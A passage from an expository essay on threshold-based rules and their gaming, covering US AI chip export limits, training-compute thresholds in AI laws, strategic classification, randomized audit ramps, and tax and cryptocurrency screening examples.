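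| Chip | TPP | Transfer rate (GB per second) | Memory bandwidth (GB per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 2,000 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 2,000 |
| H100 | About 15,800 | 900 | 3,350 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4,000 |

The 2023 rule set no limit on memory bandwidth, which is how fast a chip can read from its memory. A chip running a language model has to read the model's parameters (the numbers learned in training) from memory each time it produces a piece of text, so bandwidth often limits its speed more than calculation does. The H20 was therefore good for running trained models, though weak for training them.

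### A restriction without a number

On April 9, 2025, the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. According to Nvidia's filing, quoted in TipRanks (2025), the requirement also covered any chip achieving the H20's "memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof". The stated reason was the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. The restrictions also covered AMD's MI308, and Nvidia expected a charge of $5.5 billion, according to Fortune (2025).

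This time the government named a product instead of publishing a new limit in advance. A company can't design a chip to stay below a limit it learns about only after the chip is on sale, but it also can't tell which products will remain legal, as the $5.5 billion charge shows. The government allowed H20 sales again later that year.

### Did the limits fail?

Nvidia broke no law by designing these chips. Congress made it a crime to split cash deposits to avoid a report, but the export rules did not forbid designing a chip to stay below a limit. Fortune (2025) calls the H20 Nvidia's latest attempt to make a processor that complied with U.S. law. American officials were still unhappy about such redesigns. In December 2023 Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, warned that if a company redesigned a chip around a limit in a way that enabled Chinese AI, she would restrict the new chip the next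 day.

The bureau's explanation for the rewrite is good evidence that the first limit largely failed. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, later reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, which were legal to export until the rewrite. V3 was among the strongest openly available models when it came out in December 2024.

The limits arguably succeeded in part, because Chinese buyers got worse chips. DeepSeek's engineers had to spend effort overlapping data transfers with calculation during training, effort that owners of unrestricted chips could have spent elsewhere. The second limit put buyers at a greater disadvantage, because a Chinese company needs almost seven H20s to match the processing power of one H100 and has to pay for the electricity and connections of all seven.

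So the 2022 limit reduced chip quality only slightly, while the 2023 limit held back training much more than the use of trained models. These effects alone don't show how much either limit slowed Chinese AI, because that also depends on smuggled, rented and Chinese-made chips.

A buyer can also break the rules by how it uses a chip that was legal to sell. Separate rules restrict the use of chips in large supercomputers, and one group claimed that Tencent had very probably broken them by installing Nvidia's H20s in a facility used to train a large model (Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*).

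Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia at the time, objected to the controls for another reason, arguing that they would encourage Chinese alternatives and shut American companies out of the market. If he was right, even a limit that nobody could design around might have been a mistake.

### Licences for more powerful chips

In December 2025 President Trump announced that he would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X in exchange for a 25% fee, according to JD Supra (2026). The H200 has about the same TPP as the H100 and more memory bandwidth. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) began considering licences case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB per second. Chips above either limit still faced a presumption of denial.

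The bureau appears to have set these limits to fit existing products. By AMD's published figures, the MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900 and a memory bandwidth of 6,000 GB/s, so it falls just inside both limits.

Exporters of chips below the limits still need a licence and must meet further conditions. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists independent testing in the United States, checks on buyers, and a cap on shipments to China at half the quantity that goes to American customers. Democrats in Congress called the change a huge mistake that would help the Chinese military, while Huang argued that AI systems around the world should run on American technology (Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026)).

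By May 2026 the United States had cleared ten Chinese companies to buy H200s, but they had held back after guidance from the Chinese government, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* (2026). Li (2026) reported in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* that deliveries were still negligible in July.

Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's product family to China in the quarter ending October 25. On November 17 its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company had stopped shipping them. She gave no public reason. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China, according to Financial Express. Nvidia's chair, Harvey Jones, said that national security was "making major changes in our marketplace" (Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia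 Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026)). Because Beijing was also restricting imports, these sales figures are weak evidence of how well the American limits work.

### Renting chips instead of buying them

A Chinese company could avoid the chip limits by renting computing power from a data centre in another country. The Bureau of Industry and Security had previously advised that export rules did not cover providing computing power as a service, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). It changed its position in November 2026 with a rule meant to stop companies from evading the restrictions this way (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026)).

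A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that gives a company based in China, or another restricted country, access to a total TPP of more than 12,000,000. That is about 750 H100s or H200s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A supplier also counts as knowing if it is aware of a high probability that its chips will be used this way, and data centres that already exceed the threshold have 90 days to get a licence (Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026)).

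The obvious way to evade the cutoff is to rent 700 chips from each of several data centres, so the rule adds up computing power across linked sites, including sites that share workloads (National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026)). Splitting a single training run across several sites would probably link them, but a company might still run separate jobs at unconnected sites.

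The rule also covers customers who train models for companies from restricted countries, which makes it harder to use an intermediary. If a data centre refuses to identify its customers, the supplier is presumed to know of a prohibited use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The bureau can also notify a supplier directly that it needs a licence, much as the government did with the H20.

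Chips with a total TPP of 12,000,000 can perform up to 7.5 × 10¹⁷ 16-bit operations per second. At 40% of that speed, they would perform about 9.5 × 10²⁴ operations in a year, close to the amount of training compute at which European law imposes extra duties on an AI model.

### Training compute as a legal trigger

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Three laws use it to determine which developers have extra duties.

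| Law | Cutoff | Main duties | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ operations | Notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents | August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ | Publish a safety framework and reports on new models, report critical incidents | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 |

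In California, only developers with annual revenue above $500 million have to publish the framework. New York has a similar revenue condition. A developer can therefore be below one cutoff and above another, as under the Spanish tax rules, where companies bunched below only one of two revenue cutoffs.

These cutoffs resemble the chip limits, but crossing them has milder consequences. A developer that trains a model with 2 × 10²⁵ operations may still sell it in Europe, but has to do more testing and paperwork.

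### How developers count operations

The common estimate for a language model is

C = 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. For each token, the model needs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four more to work out how to correct its parameters.

Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. Its training compute comes to 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the European cutoff and below the American ones. DeepSeek's V3 used 37 billion parameters per token and 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the European cutoff.

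A developer can also count from the hardware:

C = chips × seconds × maximum operations per second × share of the maximum achieved

DeepSeek reported using 2.788 million chip-hours for V3, or about 10¹⁰ seconds on one chip. An H800 can perform up to 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. If the chips achieved a third of that rate, the total is again 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. The two estimates agree partly because the one-third figure is an assumption, but a regulator could check that figure against a developer's records.

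The Commission's July 2025 guidelines accept either method and allow a margin of error of 30%. Developers are supposed to estimate the total computation before the main training run begins. The total includes computation used for later fine-tuning, which adapts a trained model with further examples, and for generating training data.

The computation used to generate training data can push a model over the cutoff. Suppose a developer plans a training run of 9.5 × 10²⁴ operations and uses an existing model with 400 billion parameters to generate a trillion tokens of training data. Generating each token takes about two operations per parameter, or 8 × 10²³ operations in all. This brings the total to 1.03 × 10²⁵, just above the cutoff.

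Under the guidelines, a company that modifies another company's finished model becomes responsible for the result as a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, that means more than 10²⁵. If the company can't find out the original figure, it uses a third of the legal cutoff instead. California's law also counts the compute used for fine-tuning and other material changes that a developer makes to an earlier model.

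### How capability rises below the line

The cutoffs are meant to identify models with dangerous capabilities, using compute as a proxy for capability. The relationship between compute and capability changes over time, even if no developer is trying to avoid a law.

Better training methods are one reason a fixed compute cutoff becomes outdated. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance at predicting text had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. At that rate, a model that needed 10²⁵ operations would need only 1.25 × 10²⁴ two years later. The estimate is only a rough guide to how fast the cutoff becomes outdated, because it is based on text prediction rather than dangerous capabilities.

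Distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one, can raise capability much faster. In January 2025 DeepSeek fine-tuned several smaller models on about 800,000 examples, mostly written by its reasoning model R1. One of them, with 32 billion parameters, beat OpenAI's o1-mini on several mathematics and coding tests. By the formula, that model's original training took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations. The fine-tuning would have added well under 1%, far below the one-third threshold in the European guidelines.

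Developers can also get better answers from a model by using more computation each time it runs. In December 2024 the ARC Prize Foundation tested a preview of OpenAI's o3 on visual puzzles. It solved 75.7% of them at the lower-compute setting and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computation. Training compute was the same in both tests, so a law that counts only training compute would treat the two settings alike.

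Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, concluded in 2025 that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, an earlier OpenAI model that was weaker in most respects. OpenAI had found that it could improve its models faster by putting more effort into the later stages of training, especially training in step-by-step reasoning, than by making the first stage larger.

This is an example of drift rather than evasion. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, after President Trump had revoked a federal reporting rule with a cutoff of 10²⁶ operations and before California had passed its law. OpenAI also had good commercial reasons to choose the cheaper method, whether or not a law counted operations.

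### Has anyone deliberately stayed below?

There is no publicly documented case of a developer limiting or misreporting its training compute to avoid one of these laws. Nvidia, by contrast, openly said that its A800 chip met the government's test.

Incentives may explain the difference. A chip above the export limit was worth almost nothing in China without a licence, so Nvidia had a great deal to gain by staying below it. An AI developer that gets below a compute cutoff mainly saves the cost of testing and reporting, and the largest developers already do much of that work. A company that cut a planned training run from 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations to 10²⁵ would give up a third of the compute and could end up with a weaker product. A small company planning to use 1.05 × 10²⁵ would have to give up only about 5%.

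Evasion would also be hard to detect. Many developers no longer publish their training compute, and too few models come near a cutoff each year to use the bunching methods that worked on hundreds of thousands of Spanish tax records. A 30% margin of error would blur any cluster further. So the lack of known cases is only weak evidence that nobody has evaded a cutoff.

### Arguments for and against compute cutoffs

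Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who study AI governance, argued for using compute as the cutoff in *Training Compute Thresholds* in 2024. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, but can't test a model's capabilities until the model exists. Compute is also fairly easy to measure and hard to fake, because a large run needs thousands of chips and leaves records with data centres. And a compute cutoff exempts small developers, who can't afford runs of that size.

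Heim and Koessler recommend using training compute only as a first filter, to identify models that deserve a closer look. They consider it too crude a measure of risk to determine which safety measures a developer has to take.

Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the cutoffs are shortsighted and likely to fail. She wrote that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly, because data quality, distillation and the computation used when a model runs all affect what it can do. She recommended cutoffs that adjust over time and an index that combines compute with other measures of risk.

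Another difficulty is that a single cutoff can't suit every kind of model. The federal order that Trump revoked set a cutoff of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological data, a thousandth of the general one, because a specialised model might be dangerous at a much smaller size.

Part of the disagreement is about how much it matters that a compute cutoff misses smaller models. It matters less if the largest new models pose most of the risk, because the cutoff will catch those before release. If small models soon become just as dangerous, the cutoff will miss many of the cases it was meant for. The evidence on algorithms and distillation suggests that models below a fixed cutoff will eventually gain dangerous abilities, but usually some time after a larger model has had them. That delay gives regulators a warning, provided they study the larger models and act on what they find.

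A fixed cutoff also raises more false alarms over time. As chips get cheaper, more developers can afford 10²⁵ operations, including developers whose models are no longer among the most capable. Inflation has caused the same problem for the $10,000 cash report.

### Other triggers and powers of designation

The EU AI Act considers more than training compute. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to have capabilities that justify extra duties, but its developer can argue that it doesn't pose the risks those duties address. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as subject to those duties, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It considers factors such as the number of parameters, the quality of the data, test results and the number of users. The Act presumes that a model has a large impact on the European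 market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

Designation reduces the benefit of staying just below the cutoff. A developer that stopped at 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations would avoid the automatic presumption, but the Commission could still impose the duties if the model performed like those above the cutoff. The listed factors also give developers more warning than Nvidia had about the H20.

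California's law grants no comparable power. A state department has to recommend changes to the definitions every year, starting in 2027, but only the legislature can make them. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 also covered models distilled from a model above the cutoff, if the compute for the distillation cost more than $5 million. DeepSeek's small distilled models would have cost far less than that to fine-tune.

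A regulator can designate only a model it knows about. Developers must notify the Commission only when a model passes 10²⁵ operations, so the Commission depends on public tests, user numbers and the scientific panel to find models the cutoff misses.

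## Moving the cutoff and making it random

A rule-maker can predict how people will respond to a cutoff and set it where it will sort them correctly after they respond, instead of designating cases one by one, as the European Commission can. The rule-maker can also flag people by lottery, with odds that rise gradually with their score.

### A cutoff that allows for the response

The study of such rules is called strategic classification, after the paper by Hardt and colleagues. In their game, the rule-maker publishes her rule first, and people then change their scores in response. She wants to classify as many people as possible correctly, judged by their original scores. She knows how hard it is for them to change their scores, so she can choose the rule that will work best after they respond.

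In the earlier example, a tax office audits traders with yearly sales above $10,000, and a gain of $500 and a cost of 25 cents per dollar give an evasion band $2,000 wide. In this section, large traders are those who would sell more than $10,000 if there were no audits, and small traders are the rest.

Now the office lowers the cutoff to $8,000. A large trader would have to turn away more than $2,000 of sales to get below it, which would cost her more than the $500 she would gain. So she accepts the audit, and the office again catches everyone whose true score is above $10,000.

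Small traders pay for this. Of the 570 traders in the earlier table, 230 would sell between $8,000 and $10,000, and each now gains by cutting sales to $8,000. That costs the 120 in the lower half of this range about $125 each and the 110 in the upper half about $375 each, or $56,250 in all. The office would record no misses and no false alarms, but the small traders would have prevented the false alarms at their own expense.

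In that table, however, only about 60% of the traders in the first $1,000 above the cutoff moved below it, as did a third of those in the next $1,000. If small traders responded to the $8,000 cutoff in the same proportions, the office would audit 121 of them, and the other 109 would lose sales.

In *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, Braverman and Garg (2020) call the effort that qualified people waste in this way the "cost of strategy". They subtract it from a rule's accuracy to get the rule's "efficiency". In their example, people with a score of 50 or more are qualified, and each extra point takes effort worth a third of the value of passing. A pass mark of 52 sorts everyone correctly, but people who score 50 or 51 have to raise their scores to pass, even though the examiner could already see that they were qualified.

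### Where shifting works and where it fails

Many rules use more than one feature. Hardt and colleagues found a fast method for such rules that works when each possible input has a price and switching to a more expensive one costs the difference. For the school that counts books, going from 50 books to 100 costs the price of 50 books. People can switch for free between inputs with the same price, so no published rule can separate those inputs, and the rule-maker may as well use the price as the score and look for the best cutoff. The method takes a sample of people whose correct classification is known, allows for how they would respond, and keeps the cutoff that makes the fewest errors.

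The sample has to show people before they responded to the rule, which may be hard to arrange once a rule is in use. If costs lack this structure, finding a near-optimal rule is NP-hard, even if the rule-maker knows the right answer for every person.

Hardt and colleagues also tested the method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. It was more accurate than a support vector machine, a standard type of classifier, even when they had considerably misjudged the spammers' costs and there was only a little gaming. But the spammers' responses were simulated, so the test is stronger evidence that the method tolerates wrong cost estimates than it is for any claim about real spammers.

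A larger problem is that costs differ between people. Suppose the office sets its $8,000 cutoff for traders who lose 25 cents per dollar, but a minority lose only 12.5 cents. Their band is $4,000 wide, so large traders in this group can escape with sales of up to $12,000. If the minority lose 50 cents instead, their band is only $1,000 wide, and small traders on course to sell $9,500 do better to accept an audit that the office didn't intend for them.

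Either way, the office makes more mistakes about the minority, because it chose the cutoff to suit the majority. Braverman and Garg prove this for a family of examples in which both groups are equally qualified and the rule-maker chooses a single cutoff to maximize overall accuracy.

Shifting the cutoff also does little to prevent splitting. The person with $45,000 in cash would need six deposits instead of five to stay under an $8,000 cutoff, which would cost $20 more. Sometimes the cutoff can't be shifted far enough. If escaping the audit were worth $3,000, the band would be $12,000 wide, and the office would need a cutoff below zero.

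### Odds that rise with the score

Braverman and Garg's simplest example of a random rule deals with this lack of room. Half the applicants are qualified and score 2, the other half are unqualified and score 1, and raising a score from 1 to 2 costs half of what acceptance is worth. If a fixed rule accepts only 2s, every unqualified applicant will raise their score. Everyone then scores 2, so the rule-maker has to accept everyone or no one, and she judges half of them correctly. If she instead promises to accept all the 2s and a random half of the 1s, raising a score improves an applicant's chance of acceptance by only 50 percentage points, which is worth no more than the cost of raising it. Nobody does so, and she judges 75% of the applicants correctly.

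The same idea works on a longer scale. Suppose the chance of an audit rises in a straight line from zero at sales of L to certainty at L + W. This is a ramp of width W, and a trader with sales of s on the ramp faces an audit with probability

p(s) = (s − L)/W.

If she lowers her sales by d, her chance of an audit falls by d/W. This saves her B × d/W on average and costs her c × d. She gains nothing by moving if

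B × d/W ≤ c × d, which is the same as W ≥ B/c.

The distance d cancels out, so the condition covers small and large reductions alike. A randomised cutoff therefore removes the incentive to move if its ramp is at least as wide as the evasion band would have been, which for the traders is $2,000. (At exactly that width they break even, and the calculation assumes that they then stay put.)

The next table applies several rules to the same 570 traders, assuming that everyone responds rationally and that sales are spread evenly within each $1,000. The figures for the ramps are averages.

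| Rule | Large traders missed, out of 340 | Small traders audited | Small traders who cut sales | Total loss to small traders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff at $10,000 | 190 | 0 | 0 | $0 |
| Cutoff at $9,000 | 100 | 0 | 110 | $13,750 |
| Cutoff at $8,000 | 0 | 0 | 230 | $56,250 |
| Ramp from $9,000 to $11,000 | 25 | 27.5 | 0 | $13,750 |
| Ramp from $8,000 to $10,000 | 0 | 112.5 | 0 | $56,250 |

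The ramp from $8,000 to $10,000 is no improvement on the cutoff at $8,000, because it costs small traders exactly as much and the office has to carry out a third more audits. A trader with sales of $9,500 would lose $375 by cutting them to $8,000, and under the ramp she has a 75% chance of a $500 audit, an expected cost of $375.

The cutoff at $9,000 and the ramp that starts there burden small traders equally, but the ramp misses 25 large traders instead of 100. Under the cutoff, a large trader who would otherwise sell $10,500 always escapes detection by cutting her sales. Under the ramp, she stays at $10,500 and escapes only a quarter of the time.

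Braverman and Garg use this comparison to prove that, among all rules, fixed or random, at least one of the most efficient leads everyone to stay put. They start with any rule and replace it with one that gives each person her old chance of acceptance minus the effort she spent to get it. Qualified people are no worse off, unqualified people who used to move are accepted less often, and nobody has a reason to move any more. The proof covers rules with a single score and assumes that moving to a worse score takes no effort and that two small steps never take less effort than one large one.

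It also requires the rule-maker to count the losses of qualified people in full. An office that ignored lost sales would choose the $8,000 cutoff, which makes no errors. Even an office that counts them might choose that cutoff if it considers misses serious enough. Replacing the $8,000 cutoff with the ramp centred on $10,000 saves small traders $42,500 but lets 25 large traders escape, so the change is worthwhile only if each miss does less than $1,700 of harm.

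A ramp that is too steep has almost no effect. If it ran from $9,500 to $10,500, each dollar of sales a trader gave up would save her 50 cents on average and cost her 25. She would cut her sales to $9,500, and so would everyone who would otherwise have sold between $9,500 and $11,500, as if the office had set a fixed cutoff at $9,500. This is also why a trader who knew only that a hidden cutoff was between $9,000 and $10,000 came down to $9,000.

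The less it costs to change the score, the wider the ramp has to be and the more errors result. If turning away a dollar of sales cost 12.5 cents, the ramp would have to run from $8,000 to $12,000. The office would then audit about 56 small traders and miss 49 large ones, roughly twice as many of each. If only some traders had the lower cost, a $2,000 ramp would be too steep for them, and they would treat it as a fixed cutoff at its lower end.

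### The temptation to return to a fixed line

A random rule works only if people believe the rule-maker will keep to it. Under the ramp from $9,000 to $11,000, traders have no reason to change their sales, so the office can tell from their records exactly who the large traders are. The office could then ignore the lottery, audit everyone above $10,000 and be right about all 570. But traders would expect a fixed cutoff the following year, and 190 of them would escape.

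Braverman and Garg prove that this problem affects every random rule that is more accurate than the best fixed one. An official who only wants to be right will decide at random for people with the same score only if accepting and rejecting them would be equally accurate. A rule that meets this condition at every score can't be more accurate than the best fixed rule. The extra accuracy therefore depends on commitment, which is the rule-maker's ability to apply the announced odds even when she knows that another decision would be more accurate.

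Committing to a lottery is harder when many rule-makers judge the same people. A single university has little influence on how hard applicants prepare for an admissions test, so it gains little by keeping its lottery while others keep theirs. An applicant's chance of a place also depends on how many universities she applies to, so the universities would have to coordinate their odds.

Braverman and Garg suggest making the score itself less precise. Suppose the tax office sees only an estimate of each trader's sales, which is off by up to $1,000 in either direction, with every error equally likely. If it audits everyone whose estimate is above $10,000, a trader with true sales of $9,500 has a one-in-four chance of being audited. Her odds are the same as on the ramp from $9,000 to $11,000, but the office can't go back to the exact figures because it doesn't have them.

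A legislature could introduce this noise by limiting what information officials may collect. In some of Braverman and Garg's examples, the right amount of noise made a single rule equally accurate for two groups that differed in how easily they could change their figures, and in some of these it also improved overall accuracy. However, officials would also lose information they might need for other work.

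### Drawing one of several rules

A ramp requires a single score, but *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (Geary and Gouk, 2025) extends the argument to rules with any number of features. The rule-maker announces a set of rules and the probability of each, then makes a new random draw for every decision. The best random rule is never worse than the best fixed one, because the rule-maker can give a single rule a probability of 100%.

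They also give two conditions that together make the best random rule strictly better than the best fixed rule. First, the best fixed rule must still make some errors. Second, at least two fixed rules must be equally good, and no single response can be the best answer to both. The second condition could hold when different features carry the same information.

For example, a tax office could spot under-reporting equally well from card receipts or supplier invoices. Suppose doctoring either set of records costs a trader $300, and escaping an audit is worth $500.

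| What the office checks | What she doctors | Cost | Average saving | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receipts only | Receipts | $300 | $500 | $200 |
| Either, with equal odds | Receipts | $300 | $250 | −$50 |
| Either, with equal odds | Both | $600 | $500 | −$100 |

She doctors the receipts when the rule is known, but leaves both sets alone when it is random. The office does no more checking than before.

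The proof assumes that people's best response to a rule is also the response that causes the rule-maker the most errors. This is true of evaders but not of small traders who cut their sales to avoid an audit, because cutting sales prevents false alarms. The result is therefore most convincing where only evaders respond.

Geary and Gouk also show that learning a random rule from examples takes about as much data as learning a fixed one. Like Braverman and Garg, they prove their results but don't report a field trial.

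### Why a known audit cutoff can beat random audits

A well-known result in tax theory favours the cutoff. Reinganum and Wilde (1985), in *Income Tax Compliance in a Principal-Agent Framework*, compared auditing people at random, whatever income they report, with announcing a cutoff and auditing everyone who reports less. They found that random audits are never better than the best cutoff and can be worse. When taxes and fines are fixed sums, a cutoff is also the cheapest way to get people to report truthfully.

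An invented example with a proportional tax shows why. A country has 1,000 taxpayers, of whom 300 earn $20,000, 400 earn $40,000 and 300 earn $60,000. The tax rate is 25%, so they owe $10 million. An audit always reveals a person's true income, and anyone who has lied pays the missing tax plus a fine equal to a quarter of that missing tax. The authority can afford 300 audits.

If the authority picks people to audit at random, each has a 30% chance of being chosen. Hiding a dollar of tax then costs 37.5 cents on average, so everyone reports nothing and the authority collects $3.75 million. If it instead audits everyone who reports less than $40,000, nobody falsely reports less than that. People with $20,000 or $40,000 report truthfully, people with $60,000 report $40,000, and the authority collects $8.5 million.

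The 300 highest earners bunch exactly at the cutoff. The authority expected this when it chose the rule, so the bunching does not show that the rule failed. To stop it, the authority would have to raise the cutoff to $60,000 and audit 700 people. The extra 400 audits would bring in $1.5 million, so they would be worthwhile only if each cost less than $3,750.

The result also depends on commitment. In the example, all 300 people audited told the truth, so the authority finds nothing. Caltech's *The Tax Compliance*, a 1986 magazine article on this research, explains that the authority must carry out these audits anyway, because otherwise high earners would start to report much less. An official who had to justify each audit by the money it raised would probably stop auditing.

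The theory also assumes that taxpayers are risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about the average outcome. But most people prefer a certain payment to a gamble with the same average, so random audits would deter many people more than the theory predicts.

This does not contradict the case for a ramp, because Reinganum and Wilde compare the cutoff with audits that ignore what people report, whereas a ramp sets the odds of a check by the score. The tax authority in their model also has a different goal. It wants revenue and accepts missing some high earners, while the office in the trader example wants to catch evaders.

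According to Caltech, the economists Kim Border and Joel Sobel later found audit schemes that beat both the cutoff and purely random audits. In these schemes, the chance of an audit falls as reported income rises, and people whose audits show they told the truth get a rebate. Border didn't expect rebates to become law, partly because honest people who weren't audited would get nothing.

The American tax authority of the time did not commit itself in this way. It kept its scoring formula secret and audited the returns that looked most profitable to audit. Reinganum, Wilde and Michael Graetz later modelled this behaviour with two income levels and two kinds of taxpayer, those who always comply and those who lie if they expect to gain. If the share of willing liars grows, the authority has more reason to audit, so each of them lies less often. In the model, this drop exactly offsets the increase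 in willing liars, and the number of lies stays the same.

The closest the tax authority came to committing itself to audits was a computer program that compared tax returns with employers' reports. Anyone who declared lower wages than their employer had reported was certain to face an audit, so there was no point in underreporting them. Automation makes such a commitment easier to keep because no official has to decide whether an audit is worth the trouble.

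The authority also ran about 50,000 completely random audits every two or three years and used the results to build its scoring formula. Random checks are useful for this even if they deter nobody, because they include some of the people who have learned to look ordinary and would be missed by checking only suspicious scores.

### A published audit line in Italy

Italy has tested a published audit cutoff on a large scale. Under a system called the Sector Studies, the tax agency estimated how much revenue each small firm should have, based on details the firm submitted. The firm saw this figure in software just before filing its tax return. If it declared at least that much, the law exempted it from audits under the system.

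*Audit Rule Disclosure and Tax Compliance* (Di Gregorio, Paradisi and Sartori, 2024) uses more than 26 million files from 2007 to 2016. Declared revenue bunched strongly just above the firms' individual cutoffs. The bunching was larger where other measures pointed to more tax evasion, which suggests that many firms declared just enough to be safe.

From 2011, a reform gave firms above the cutoff more protection from audits and promised closer attention to those below it. The agency introduced it in different sectors at different times, which allowed the researchers to compare sectors. As expected, firms that had been below their cutoffs declared relatively more and firms that had been above declared relatively less, but the increases were larger. Over six years, average declared revenue in the sectors covered by the reform rose by about 12%, and average gross profit by 16.2%.

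Spanish companies also bunched at an audit line, but they escaped closer monitoring by declaring less, whereas Italian firms had to declare more. The bunching in Italy therefore led some firms to report revenue they would otherwise have hidden. Italian firms also found it hard to cancel out the increase by inflating their costs, because higher costs raised the revenue that the agency expected. They learned the exact cutoff only after the year had ended, when it was too late to turn customers away.

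The 16.2% measures the effect of widening the gap in audit risk at a cutoff firms already knew, so it can't show directly what publishing the cutoff achieves. Di Gregorio and colleagues use a model to conclude that the published cutoff did better than a secret rule that gave every firm the same audit risk. An earlier version of the study, *Audit Rule Disclosure and Tax Compliance* (Di Gregorio and Paradisi, 2022), estimated that publishing the cutoff raised declared revenue by 6.3% to 7.7%. That estimate also comes from a model, because the data contain no period when the cutoffs were secret. There is strong evidence that firms respond to a published cutoff, but the comparison with random audits is mostly theoretical.

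### Random screening of transactions

Nershi found trades bunching just below the 1,000 dollar or euro screening threshold. She suggests that cryptocurrency exchanges could screen customers at random, with odds that depend on transaction size. She argues that this would be cheap, would not add to the burden on exchanges and customers, and would be hard for criminals to avoid. Launderers usually move large sums, so even if they escape several times, they are likely to be screened eventually.

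The ramp has to start at zero because customers can split their trades. If it started at $500, a launderer could make any number of $500 trades without being screened. Suppose the chance of screening is 5% for a $100 trade, 50% for $1,000 and 100% for $2,000 or more. The table shows what happens to someone who sells $10,000 of Bitcoin in equal trades.

| Trades | Chance of screening per trade | Chance of at least one screening |
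|---|---|---|
| 1 of $10,000 | 100% | 100% |
| 10 of $1,000 | 50% | 99.9% |
| 100 of $100 | 5% | 99.4% |
| 1,000 of $10 | 0.5% | 99.3% |

Splitting a large trade barely helps the trader, because each smaller trade is less likely to be screened but there are more of them. Under the fixed cutoff, eleven trades of just under $1,000 would all have escaped screening.

The same arithmetic applies to honest customers. Someone who makes a $100 trade every week has a better than even chance of being screened within 14 weeks. Screening is free and happens only once, so this matters less. But Nershi's claim that the burden wouldn't grow depends on how low the odds are and how many small customers an exchange has.

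### Trying again until it works

Random flagging works poorly against anyone who can try repeatedly. Suppose an exchange asks a customer for documents when he tries to sell $1,000 of Bitcoin, and he refuses, opens another account and tries again. If he has a 50% chance of avoiding the request each time, he needs two attempts on average. If the chance of being flagged instead rises steadily from 0% at $9,000 to 100% at $11,000, someone at $10,500 has a 25% chance of escaping on the first attempt and a 76% chance of escaping at least once in five. If people can keep trying and a flag has no lasting effect, everyone below $11,000 eventually gets through, just as they would with a fixed cutoff at $11,000.

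Geary and Gouk's method makes a new random draw for every decision, so it has this weakness wherever one person can ask for several decisions. A rule-maker can instead draw once per person and keep the result, so that a second attempt gets the same answer as the first. She must be able to recognise the person for this to work, and a new account in someone else's name would still get a new draw. She could also attach consequences to the first flag, for example by having staff follow up on customers who abandon a sale when asked for documents.

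### Equal treatment and legal certainty

Two traders with identical sales of $10,000 might be treated differently under a ramp, and the one who is audited can fairly object. Braverman and Garg note that the law may require identical outcomes for applicants with identical features. Geary and Gouk expect existing regulations to limit the use of random rules in some fields, and suggest that those regulations may need rethinking.

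One reply is that both traders on the ramp had the same odds. A fixed cutoff also treats very similar people differently, such as traders with sales of $10,000 and $10,001. But unlike traders on a ramp, those two could have known in advance what would happen.

How serious this is depends on what a flag leads to. An honest trader who is audited loses some time and money, and the office can correct its mistake once it has seen her books. A lottery for export licences would be much harder to defend, because a chip company can't plan production around a 50% chance of being allowed to sell the product.

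Random decisions are also harder to check. An official who spares a friend can say it was chance, and nobody can prove otherwise from a single case. An agency could guard against this by drawing the numbers in public or by having an outside auditor compare the announced odds with a year's results.

If a consequence can be scaled, a rule-maker can create the same incentives without a lottery. Instead of giving a trader with sales of $9,500 a 25% chance of a full audit, the office could give every such trader an audit a quarter as burdensome. Giving up a dollar of sales would save her as much as it does on the ramp, so she would have no more reason to reduce her sales, and traders with equal sales would get equal treatment. Fox and Goldin recommend this sliding scale for tax law. It suits fees and inspections better than a bank's cash report, since a bank either files the report or doesn't.

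## Rules that add up activity over time

The American cash report adds up deposits for only one business day at a time, so someone who brings in $9,900 every day can bank $297,000 in 30 days without triggering it.

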